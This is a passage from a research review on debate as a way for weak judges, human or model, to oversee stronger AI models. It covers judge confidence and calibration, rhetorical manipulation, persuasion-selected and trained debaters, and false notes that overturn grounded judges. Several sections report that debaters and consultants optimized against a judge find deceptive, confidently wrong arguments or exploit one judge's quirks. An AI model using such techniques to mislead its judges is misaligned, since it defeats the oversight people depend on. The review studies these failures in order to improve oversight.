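The 8.6 points are half the difference between two groups of judges. The first speaker won 66.9% of the votes when using a technique and 49.7% when the opponent used one. In ordinary debates, the first speaker won 70.8%. Compared with that baseline, the techniques gained nothing for the first speaker and 21 points for the second. Chance may account for some of this imbalance, since only 72 people judged ordinary debates. But the second speaker also had the last word, and rhetoric may work best then.

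The experiment's design makes the result hard to apply to real debates. When Liu and colleagues added a technique to one side, they rewrote only that side's arguments and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was answering a speech that the judge never saw. It could not point out a fallacy, translate the jargon or complain that a long speech contained little evidence. The experiment therefore measures how rhetoric affects judges when nobody challenges it.

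Liu and colleagues also selected the manipulated debates for persuasiveness. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise they regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and typical jargon or fallacies would probably have less effect. This selection matters less if the concern is AI trained to win, because training would also favour whatever sways the judge. A debater optimized against human judges could do better than one screened on models.

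The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason. A judge was not necessarily wrong to give more weight to the side with more reasons, so the 11.1-point estimate for length may include some legitimate persuasion.

Recognizing a technique may weaken it, so it might have helped if the opponent had exposed it. The 88 judges who later identified the side using a technique had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and some may have called the side they rejected biased. They were also no more accurate than the rest. Judges were poor at noticing the techniques, reporting bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. Familiarity with the particular bias did not protect judges from it.

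Liu and colleagues also report a strong effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never varied within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest (72% and 66% accuracy) and second in the two hardest (51% and 29%). The difference may therefore reflect only the difficulty of the stories. This does not affect the estimate of 8.6 points, since both sides used every technique in every story.

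Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and 107 of them chose 6 or 7. Fewer than half of these confident verdicts were right. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully across confidence levels, so sending the low-confidence verdicts to an expert would have caught no more errors than sending the same number chosen at random.

More confident judges were somewhat more likely to side with the debater using a rhetorical technique. The odds of doing so rose by 19% with each point of confidence. If a judge at level 4 had a 50% chance of siding with that debater, a judge at level 7 would have a 63% chance. The trend was uneven from level to level and only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was one of many exploratory comparisons. If the trend is real, judges swayed by rhetoric tend to report more confidence in their verdicts than other judges do.

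### Whether high confidence can be trusted

Unlike Liu's judges, Carro's human judges were more often right when they were more confident. In the combined results from the main debate group and the human discussion groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those given with at least 85. About 60 verdicts, 27.6% of the total, had a confidence of at least 85. Calibrated judges would get at most 15% of these wrong, but Carro's judges got 25% wrong, so they were overconfident.

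The different confidence scales do not explain the disagreement. Liu's top two levels contain 29% of the judges, and verdicts at 85 or above make up almost the same share in Carro's study. So the most confident quarter or so of verdicts were right 75% of the time in one study and less than 50% of the time in the other. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few verdicts.

Biased rhetoric does not fully explain the wrong verdicts either. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right only 51% of the time in ordinary debates, so overall they could not tell which debater was right even without manipulation. Their accuracy was about the same in the manipulated debates, but the techniques helped the debater accusing the real culprit as often as the opposing debater, so any effects on accuracy would largely cancel out.

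When accuracy is that low, confidence can be only a weak guide to which verdicts are right. If the most confident 29% of Liu's judges had been right 75% of the time, as Carro's were, an overall accuracy of 52% would mean that the other judges were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The choice of questions probably did the most to weaken the link between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect by taking the person whom earlier readers of the story had most suspected. In one story, about a stolen diamond necklace, many judges fixed on a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide it. The decisive clue was a set of heel marks that another guest had left in the carpet. Of the judges who explained their verdict in this story, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others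 25%. A judge who finds the pockets convincing has good reason to feel sure. If confidence reflects how well the visible evidence seems to fit together, confident judges will tend to be right in stories where the evidence points to the culprit and wrong in stories where it points to someone else. These opposite patterns could cancel out when averaged over two easy stories and two hard ones. Plotting accuracy against confidence separately for each story would test this.

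Carro's debates moved people towards the truth more often than away from it. In the main group of 92 judges, 19 changed from a wrong answer to a right one and four changed from right to wrong. Judges who found the debate convincing had therefore usually been convinced of something true, so their confidence was some evidence that they were right. This can easily reverse, as it did for the models given wrong beliefs, which were most confident when they agreed with the false belief.

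Even so, when Carro's judges gave a verdict with a confidence of at least 75, they were wrong 26% of the time, compared with 6% for Khan's judges. Carro's judges had only the debaters' statements to go on, while Khan's could rely on checked quotations.

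## Language models as judges

Khan and colleagues also gave the transcripts from their human experiment to GPT-4-Turbo, the model that had written the speeches. The human judges were underconfident in debates, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol, most of all in consultancy. Since the transcripts were the same, the difference must come from the judges or from how the researchers measured confidence. The human judges used a scale that stopped at 95%, whereas the model's confidence came from token probabilities, which can get very close to 100%.

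In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo judged 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies correctly, compared with 88% and 78% for human judges. Its accuracy in consultancies stayed low even when only its few most confident verdicts were counted. Its accuracy was higher in debates, whatever share of verdicts was counted.

The model was better calibrated in interactive debates. Khan and colleagues think this is because the transcripts included the human judge's messages. In similar transcripts from Michael's study, judges often wrote which answer they were leaning towards.

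The way Khan and colleagues produced the speeches may have added to the overconfidence. They measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence with the same prompt it had used to pick the most persuasive draft of each speech, so the speeches had already been selected to persuade this judge. In a debate, both sides have this advantage and it partly cancels out, but a consultant has no opponent. This would help explain why the model was most overconfident when judging consultants, though Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

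### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. The model generates this number as text, and many models give a high one almost every time. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models discussed problems with each other without a judge, and between 78.5% and 95.6% of all stated confidences were exactly 100. Before the discussion, stated confidence had almost no correlation with being right (0.02 to 0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On one set of hard arithmetic problems, the model Ministral reported a mean confidence of 98 after discussion and was right 14% of the time.

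Newer models can do much better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 which of two AI responses was better and had it state a probability for each. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time on RewardBench and 91% of the time on JudgeBench, two standard sets of such pairs.

Researchers can instead measure the judge's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". This avoids the model's habit of writing round numbers, but the probabilities also reflect any preference it has for a letter or position. Khan and colleagues expected the base version of GPT-4, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, to give better calibrated probabilities, but they could not use it because it always chose A. The probabilities also depend on when researchers read them.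 If the judge has just written several sentences concluding that A is right, the next token will almost certainly be A, however weak the reasoning was.

Another approach is to ask the model for its verdict several times, with some randomness in its output, and treat the share of votes for the majority verdict as its confidence. Three votes can only give 67% or 100%, so fine distinctions need many more. The larger problem is that a model may repeat the same mistake. Khan and colleagues found that a majority of three votes removed 19% of GPT-4-Turbo's errors in debates, and more votes did not help further. In consultancies, voting made accuracy slightly worse. Voting evidently cancelled out some random errors in debate, but most errors in consultancy were consistent. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case, a commercial judge called JEV that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text.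 It changed none of its verdicts across 96 repeated requests, so the share of votes would have been 100% for both right and wrong verdicts.

The remaining method is to swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes. A judge that picks a different answer after the swap is right once, so its accuracy across the two orders is 50%. Khan and colleagues therefore expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% in these cases. Its confidence was lower than usual on average, but still above 98% in 25% of the cases.

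Averaging the two readings corrects this. If $p_1(A,B)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the first answer when A comes first, the averaged probability of A is

$$\bar p(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\bigr].$$

If a judge puts 98% on whichever answer comes first, averaging its confidence over both orders gives 50%. Li and colleagues found that, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaging raised the chance that a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one, from 82% to 91%. Averaging hardly changed this figure for JEV, which was seldom confident when the order changed its verdict. Agreement after a swap is limited evidence that a verdict is right, because a judge that finds a false argument convincing will usually find it convincing in either order.

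*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes estimating a judge's uncertainty with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations. This could avoid the distortions in a judge's stated confidence, but the probes still need labelled examples for training.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the judge's confidence to reward debaters in training, which required well-calibrated probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's stated probabilities were overconfident and clustered near 0% and 100%. It also agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every right answer would also accept 44% of the wrong ones, so it could be right in at most 78% of consultancies.

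To fix this, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts of the human judges in Michael's and Khan's experiments. They trained it to write out its confidence, but got the best calibration by using the probabilities it assigned to the tokens for the two debaters' names. These probabilities no longer clustered at the extremes. On a validation set, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy.

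Khan and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 569 examples from Michael's human debates. Its accuracy improved when they trained it to give the right answer, but fell when they trained it to imitate the judges' written reasoning. Michael's judges were overconfident at the highest confidence levels, while Khan's were underconfident in debates, so a model that learns from both may be well calibrated partly because these errors happen to offset each other.

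An easier repair is *temperature scaling*, which stretches or shrinks all of a judge's confidences by a single factor, the temperature. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature to JEV for each of three tasks, using small samples (64 labelled pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench). On new questions from the same tasks, JEV's log score improved for a task about whether answers were supported by evidence, but got worse for RewardBench and JudgeBench. The three temperatures differed widely. When JEV chose between two answers, a reported confidence of 95% would become 99% on RewardBench, 80% on JudgeBench and 66% on the evidence task.

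A correction fitted to one kind of debate may therefore be badly wrong for another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how such corrections carry over between tasks, points out that they can fail even if nobody is trying to fool the judge. In debate, one side is always trying to do so. Arnesen's validation debates predated the new debaters' training against the judge, so they could not show whether the judge would stay calibrated after that training.

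### Debates on nine tasks, with and without assigned sides

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each, a much wider range than questions about hidden stories. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with no hidden text, and the last combined text and images. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

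Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on every task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone. Gemma did worse with a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues also studied models arguing for the answer they prefer. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given by itself. In *open debate*, one debater, the protagonist, does the same, and the other has to oppose it. The researchers reused their existing debates and consultancies with assigned sides, selecting those in which the assigned answer was also the model's own choice. The model's choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

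In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Whether this improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is right 88% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancels out a gain of more than seven points on its wrong ones. If it is right 71% of the time, each point lost cancels out a gain of about two and a half. On the tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy was more accurate overall. Debate may still be preferable when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

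Kenton and colleagues told their judges to reply with "1" or "2" and recorded no probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether judges who accepted a wrong answer were less confident after a debate. Even a well-calibrated judge could be as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. For example, a judge that accepted every answer in open consultancy at 88% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the hidden-text tasks.

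Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them, as in the open protocols, than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, and so harder for the judge too. Experiments that assign wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike may therefore underestimate how often a judge will accept a consultant's own mistakes.

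To see why debates failed, the researchers read 24 that their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Twelve came from a set of logic puzzles. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In half of these, the dishonest debater won by exploiting ambiguous wording. The honest debater clearly argued badly in only two of the 12.

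Most errors by human judges in debates about stories happened because the honest debater had left out evidence. On the logic puzzles, the evidence was in the transcript, but the judge could not use it. Better debaters would not help much with this second kind of error. A judge that cannot follow a flaw exposed in the debate also has no good reason to lower its confidence because of it.

### Weighting wrong verdicts by confidence

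Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, proposed a measure that counts a wrong verdict more heavily when the judge is more confident. They start from the *persuasion override rate* (POR), the share of $N$ questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer. The *confidence-weighted* version is

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}_i]\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i},$$

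where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}_i]$ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

They calculate $c_i$ by multiplying two of the measures described above: the judge's rating of its own certainty from 1 to 5, divided by 5, and the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. In their example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give $0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$. The product is a weight, not a probability. A judge that rates its verdict 1, a random guess, and is evenly split between two answers gets a weight of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, although its chance of being right is 50%.

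The formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{CW-POR} = \text{POR} \times \frac{\text{mean confidence when wrong}}{\text{mean confidence overall}}.$$

CW-POR falls below the plain error rate when a judge is less confident in its errors than in its other verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the judge is overconfident. Of the three hypothetical judges with 80% accuracy, Judge A always reported 80% confidence and Judge C always reported 95%. With these probabilities as weights, both have a CW-POR of 20%, even though A is perfectly calibrated and C makes all its errors at 95% confidence. Judge B, which was usually unsure when wrong, scores 15.8%. CW-POR is therefore most useful alongside the plain error rate and the average confidence in wrong verdicts.

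In the experiment, one copy of a model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, and a second copy argued forcefully and emotionally for a false one. Neither could reply. A third copy then chose between them. Agarwal and Khanna repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with length limits from 30 to 300 words.

Most of the models had their lowest CW-POR when speeches were limited to between 90 and 120 words. At higher limits, Mistral's rose again, while Phi-4's stayed fairly low. Most models also did worse on the TruthfulQA questions that were not designed to trick a model. Token probabilities were generally higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, but stated confidence was less reliable. Phi-4, one of the two largest models in the test, still reported high certainty when it was wrong.

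The instructions gave the false answer an advantage because only its defender was allowed to persuade. Without rebuttals, neither side could point out that a vivid claim had no support. The results show that small models can be confidently wrong after reading two unequal statements, but a debate in which both sides are told to persuade might produce fewer such errors.

### Weak judges that reward stronger models

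Kenton's judges date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A critic could then agree or disagree, and the judge, a weaker model that could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct.

The researchers compared this with open consultancy in five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two showed no benefit. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections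 stayed about the same.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues read the judges' explanations of their correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves. In the successful pairings, judges did this in at least 91% of debates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which gained nothing from debate, did so in 82% of full consultancies but only 31% of full debates. Once a critic had given an opinion, this judge tended to summarize it.

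Judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic, so their accuracy also depended on the critic's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions, and relatively few were false accusations against right ones. When a critic endorses a wrong solution, the judge hears no objection, so one would expect the most confident errors in these cases. Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts rather than confidence in their main results, so this remains a prediction. It would be easy to check by comparing the judge's token probabilities on wrong solutions that the critic accepted with those on wrong solutions that it challenged.

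Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions when it saw only the solution, and debate helped it mostly by making it accept more of them. An overseer who assumes all model judges are too generous could therefore correct some of them in the wrong direction.

Rebuttals made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Michael, by contrast, found that people often went wrong by stopping after one round. But those people could not see the story, and the critic in Elasky's experiment had read the proposer's solution before stating its view.

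### Accepting confident verdicts and passing on the rest

Li and colleagues studied using a judge's confidence to save money without losing accuracy, although their study didn't involve debates. JEV judged each item first, and GPT-6 decided only the items on which JEV's confidence was below 90%. JEV costs less than half a percent as much as GPT-6.

On 1,610 held-out pairs of responses, JEV passed 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV had judged wrongly. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It could do better than GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes. On the harder JudgeBench pairs in this group, JEV passed on 65% to GPT-6, and the combination was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 alone (92.2% against 93.0%).

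Li and colleagues also counted the errors each judge made with at least 90% confidence. The table uses the full sets of 1,500 RewardBench pairs and 350 JudgeBench pairs.

| | JEV | GPT-6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Errors made at 90% confidence or above | 21% | 41% | 53% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 78.6% | 93.1% | 87.4% |
| Errors made at 90% confidence or above | 12% | 25% | 68% |
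| Verdicts reversed by a swap that had 90% confidence or above | 3% | 0% | 52% |

The more accurate judge was not always better at assigning low confidence to its errors. On RewardBench, Gemini was right most often, but a 90% confidence threshold would have accepted more than half of its wrong verdicts. The last row also updates Khan's result for GPT-4-Turbo. All 23 of GPT-6's reversals after a swap had less than 90% confidence, while about half of Gemini's had more than 90%, so high confidence in verdicts that reverse now depends on the model.

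Confident verdicts from JEV and GPT-6 were still fairly reliable. Of the verdicts given with at least 90% confidence, between 2.0% and 6.5% were wrong, depending on the judge and the set of questions. A calibrated judge could get up to 10% of such verdicts wrong. High-confidence verdicts still made up 41% of GPT-6's errors on RewardBench, because GPT-6 was highly confident in most of its verdicts.

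Confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy when the worse response was more elaborately written. JEV's error rate at 90% confidence or above was 7.9% in those cases, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. Confidence was useless as a guide when judges checked general prose for false statements without a source to compare it with. JEV was right 53.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 91%, and it was no more confident when right than when wrong. GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time with a mean confidence of 96%.

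Both weaknesses matter for debate. A dishonest debater tries to make a wrong answer look good, whereas nobody wrote the elaborate responses in this test specifically to fool JEV. A debate without checkable quotations also resembles the prose without a source. Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge should therefore work best in debates with evidence the judge can check. Khan's human judges had such evidence, and their confident verdicts were right more often than their less confident ones, though nobody passed the less confident ones to a stronger judge.

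An overseer would also need debates with known answers to choose the threshold. Li and colleagues estimate that with about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold that looks best carries a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious rule that allows for the small sample reduces this risk to about 5%. Both estimates assume that later cases resemble the labelled ones, so the overseer would have to choose a new threshold whenever the debaters changed.

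### Judges that can investigate for themselves

Letting a judge check the facts is one remedy for relying too much on what it reads. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. They then added a false note to the judge's instructions that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's usual verdict.

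With this note added, judges reversed up to 40% of the correct verdicts they had reached without it, across four judges and five sets of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, as the task required, but still failed the work. Judges reversed about one correct verdict in ten even when the remark came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

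Repeated votes would not have exposed these errors. Each verdict in the main comparison was already the majority of three runs, both with and without the note. A judge that reaches the same wrong verdict for the same bad reason each time will look certain if confidence is measured by agreement between runs. Brown and colleagues counted changed verdicts and did not study calibration, so it is unclear whether stated confidence or token probabilities would have revealed the errors.

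The researchers had other models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. The main cause was *over-trust* for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67% of cases) and Claude Opus 4.7 (75%). In these cases, the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. The two open models, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B, more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

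The Claude judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often in the runs where they investigated longest, though this may only be because difficult cases take longer and their verdicts are easier to overturn. The open models changed their verdicts less often in the runs where they investigated longest.

The wording of the note mattered more than its presence. In further tests with Sonnet 4.6, notes that asserted a fault moved the judge much more than notes that asked it to look for one. An expert's opinion had more effect than another model's, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A dishonest debater can likewise assert faults, cite expert opinion and express certainty. However, the same kind of note had only about half the effect when it appeared partway through the record of the agent's work instead of in the judge's instructions. A debater's claims also appear in the transcript,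 and the judge knows that they come from someone who wants to win. The opponent can also challenge those claims, whereas nobody challenged the notes in these tests.

On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. The judges in Elasky's study mostly made the opposite error, approving wrong solutions, but a capable model was usually arguing for those solutions. In both studies, judges gave too much weight to confident statements they could have checked, so which error they make may depend largely on who makes the statement.

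Brown and colleagues tried four simple defences with Sonnet 4.6. The best was a one-line instruction not to rely on earlier reviews, which reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. But the note had also corrected 30% of the verdicts that were wrong without it, and the instruction reduced this to 12%. The same trade-off could arise in debate. An instruction to distrust confident claims would protect the judge from a dishonest debater, but it would also make it harder for an honest one to change the judge's mind when the judge is leaning towards the wrong answer.

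## Debaters selected or trained to persuade the judge

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated for one set of debaters but poorly calibrated for a more persuasive set. Researchers have made debaters more persuasive by having a model write several drafts of a speech and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge, and by training debaters with rewards for winning. Both methods could make wrong verdicts rarer by bringing out better evidence for the right answer, or more common and more confident by finding arguments that this particular judge trusts too much.

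### Picking the most persuasive draft

*Best-of-N selection* means keeping the best of several drafts. In the version used by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo reads each draft without seeing the story. A placeholder replaces the opponent's argument and states only that the opponent's answer is the best choice. The draft that produces the highest probability for the debater's answer goes into the debate. In one published example, the model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after one draft and 95.4% after another. Either draft would have won the vote, but the method keeps the first, so it selects for high judge confidence as well as a favourable verdict.

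Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts can turn a judge's rare mistakes into common ones. If one in ten drafts for a wrong answer would leave the judge 95% sure of that answer, a debater who writes one draft has a 10% chance of producing such a draft, and a debater who writes 16 has an 81% chance. The honest debater also chooses among 16 drafts, so the effect on accuracy depends on which side gains more.

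Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament of 20 debaters, made from several language models with different amounts of selection. Each debater faced four opponents and argued both sides of every question. From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a system taken from chess, in which a debater rated $E_1$ should beat one rated $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

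Claude 2.1 without selection had a rating of zero by definition. GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 16 drafts, averaged 141 across the language-model judges, which implies it would win 69% of its debates against that version of Claude.

Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The trend also held for two other language-model judges, so the debaters had not just learned the quirks of GPT-4-Turbo. However, the underlying model affected the ratings more than selection did. A stronger model is probably better at both persuading and finding evidence in a story, and the tournament does not fully separate these abilities. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous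 among GPT-4-level debaters.

More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models were already good at arguing for right answers, so selection mostly helped them find deceptive arguments for wrong ones. Part of the decline also occurs because a judge that agrees too often has to accept many wrong answers. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits its accuracy to 60%. Debates between two copies of a model don't have this limit, because both copies become equally more persuasive.

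Khan and colleagues also gave human judges debates between weaker models. They collected 519 verdicts on 32 questions, using Claude 2.1 with the best of four drafts (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 with the best of 16 (rated −60). Judges were less accurate than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy in static debates ranged from 86% to 92%. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants.

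This supports the view that better debaters help people find the truth, though the questions differed between experiments and the weaker models may have been worse at reading the stories. The two weak models produced very similar results despite being 139 rating points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Ratings based on language-model judges are evidently a poor guide to what persuades people. The published results of this test include the judges' accuracy but not their confidence, so they do not show whether judges are more confident in the errors they still make with stronger debaters.

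### Selection with newer models

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers call the average of these probabilities the win rate.

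They generated 50 solutions per problem and calculated what would happen under different amounts of selection. If $n$ solutions are drawn with replacement from a pool of $N$ and the judge's favourite is kept, the solution ranked $r$ from the bottom is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n=1$ and an 18% chance when $n=10$.

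On the programming problems, increasing selection against the judge alone raised the judge's average probability that the solution was correct but lowered the share of solutions that were correct, shifting the judge toward overconfidence. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic that argued against the solution fixed the problem on the programming questions, lowering the judge's average probability and raising accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no further detectable difference, though Gould and colleagues had too few questions to rule out a small effect. They also turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money. Without it, some critics raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which could make the judge distrust the valid objection.

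### Rewarding a debater for the judge's confidence

Training can teach a debater a persuasive technique that works on many questions, whereas selection leaves the model unchanged. How strongly training encourages a debater to make the judge certain depends on how the reward is calculated from the judge's probability.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, rewarded debaters with the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the judge's probability for the debater's answer. Arnesen and colleagues used $p$ itself as the reward. Michael and colleagues had scored their human debaters by $\log_2 p$.

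| Reward | Gain from moving the judge from 50% to 60% | Gain from moving the judge from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds (Radhakrishnan) | 0.41 | 2.40 |
| Probability (Arnesen and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Logarithm of the probability (Michael and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.14 |

When a debater's reward is the log odds of the judge's probability for its side, it gains far more from removing the judge's last doubts than from winning over an undecided judge. When the reward is the logarithm of that probability, it gains more from winning over the undecided judge. Arnesen and colleagues tried both rewards, along with the probability itself, and found that the probability produced the most persuasive debaters by a narrow margin, so a stronger incentive to make the judge certain did not produce a better debater.

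Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY stories. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the opponent's. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N selection made them more so, but the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' rating. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. It may also have mattered that the debaters couldn't reply to each other, since neither could expose a false claim the other had actually made.

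Training the judge worked better. Fifty steps of training on questions with known answers raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which saw only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge improved by reading the arguments better. Even after training, it was much less accurate when the dishonest debater was rated higher than the honest one.

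Arnesen and colleagues later did find an improvement. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to hold two-round debates about QuALITY stories, using the GPT-4-Turbo judge they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers simulated the rest of the debate from each. Each speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer.

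Training made the debater more likely to give whichever speech in a pair led to higher judge confidence, and it took the size of the difference into account. If one speech led to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target probability of preferring the first was $1/(1+e^{-7(0.8-0.6)})$, or about 80%. An ordinary win-or-lose label would have treated this pair the same as one in which the speeches led to 99% and 51% confidence.

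During training, the debater's estimated win rate against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 questions. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but did not become more accurate.

Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Across versions of the debater, win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what convinced one particular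 judge.

A high correlation is good evidence that the debaters did not mainly learn to exploit one judge's peculiarities. It does not prove that their arguments were sound, because two language models may find the same bad argument convincing.

The improvement probably did not come from rebuttals. When the judge read two independent consultancies side by side, one for each answer, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. It was also as accurate on one-round debates as on two-round debates. An honest debater may therefore have helped mostly by presenting its own evidence, and evidence alone would offer little protection against a false argument that only a good rebuttal could expose.

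A judge can also become more accurate while making more errors at high confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 60% confidence and gets 75 right. After the debaters are trained, it gives all 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 79 right. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.18, and the log score improves too, but the number of errors made at 90% confidence rises from zero to 21. An overseer who accepts only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would accept all 21. Measuring how training affects confident errors therefore requires counting them directly.

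In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people evaluate a model trained on human feedback and showed that this training can produce convincing answers that are factually wrong. Arnesen and colleagues cite this danger as a reason to compare debate with consultancy. However, an evaluator's approval of a wrong answer does not show how sure they were.

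### Training a solver with and without a critic

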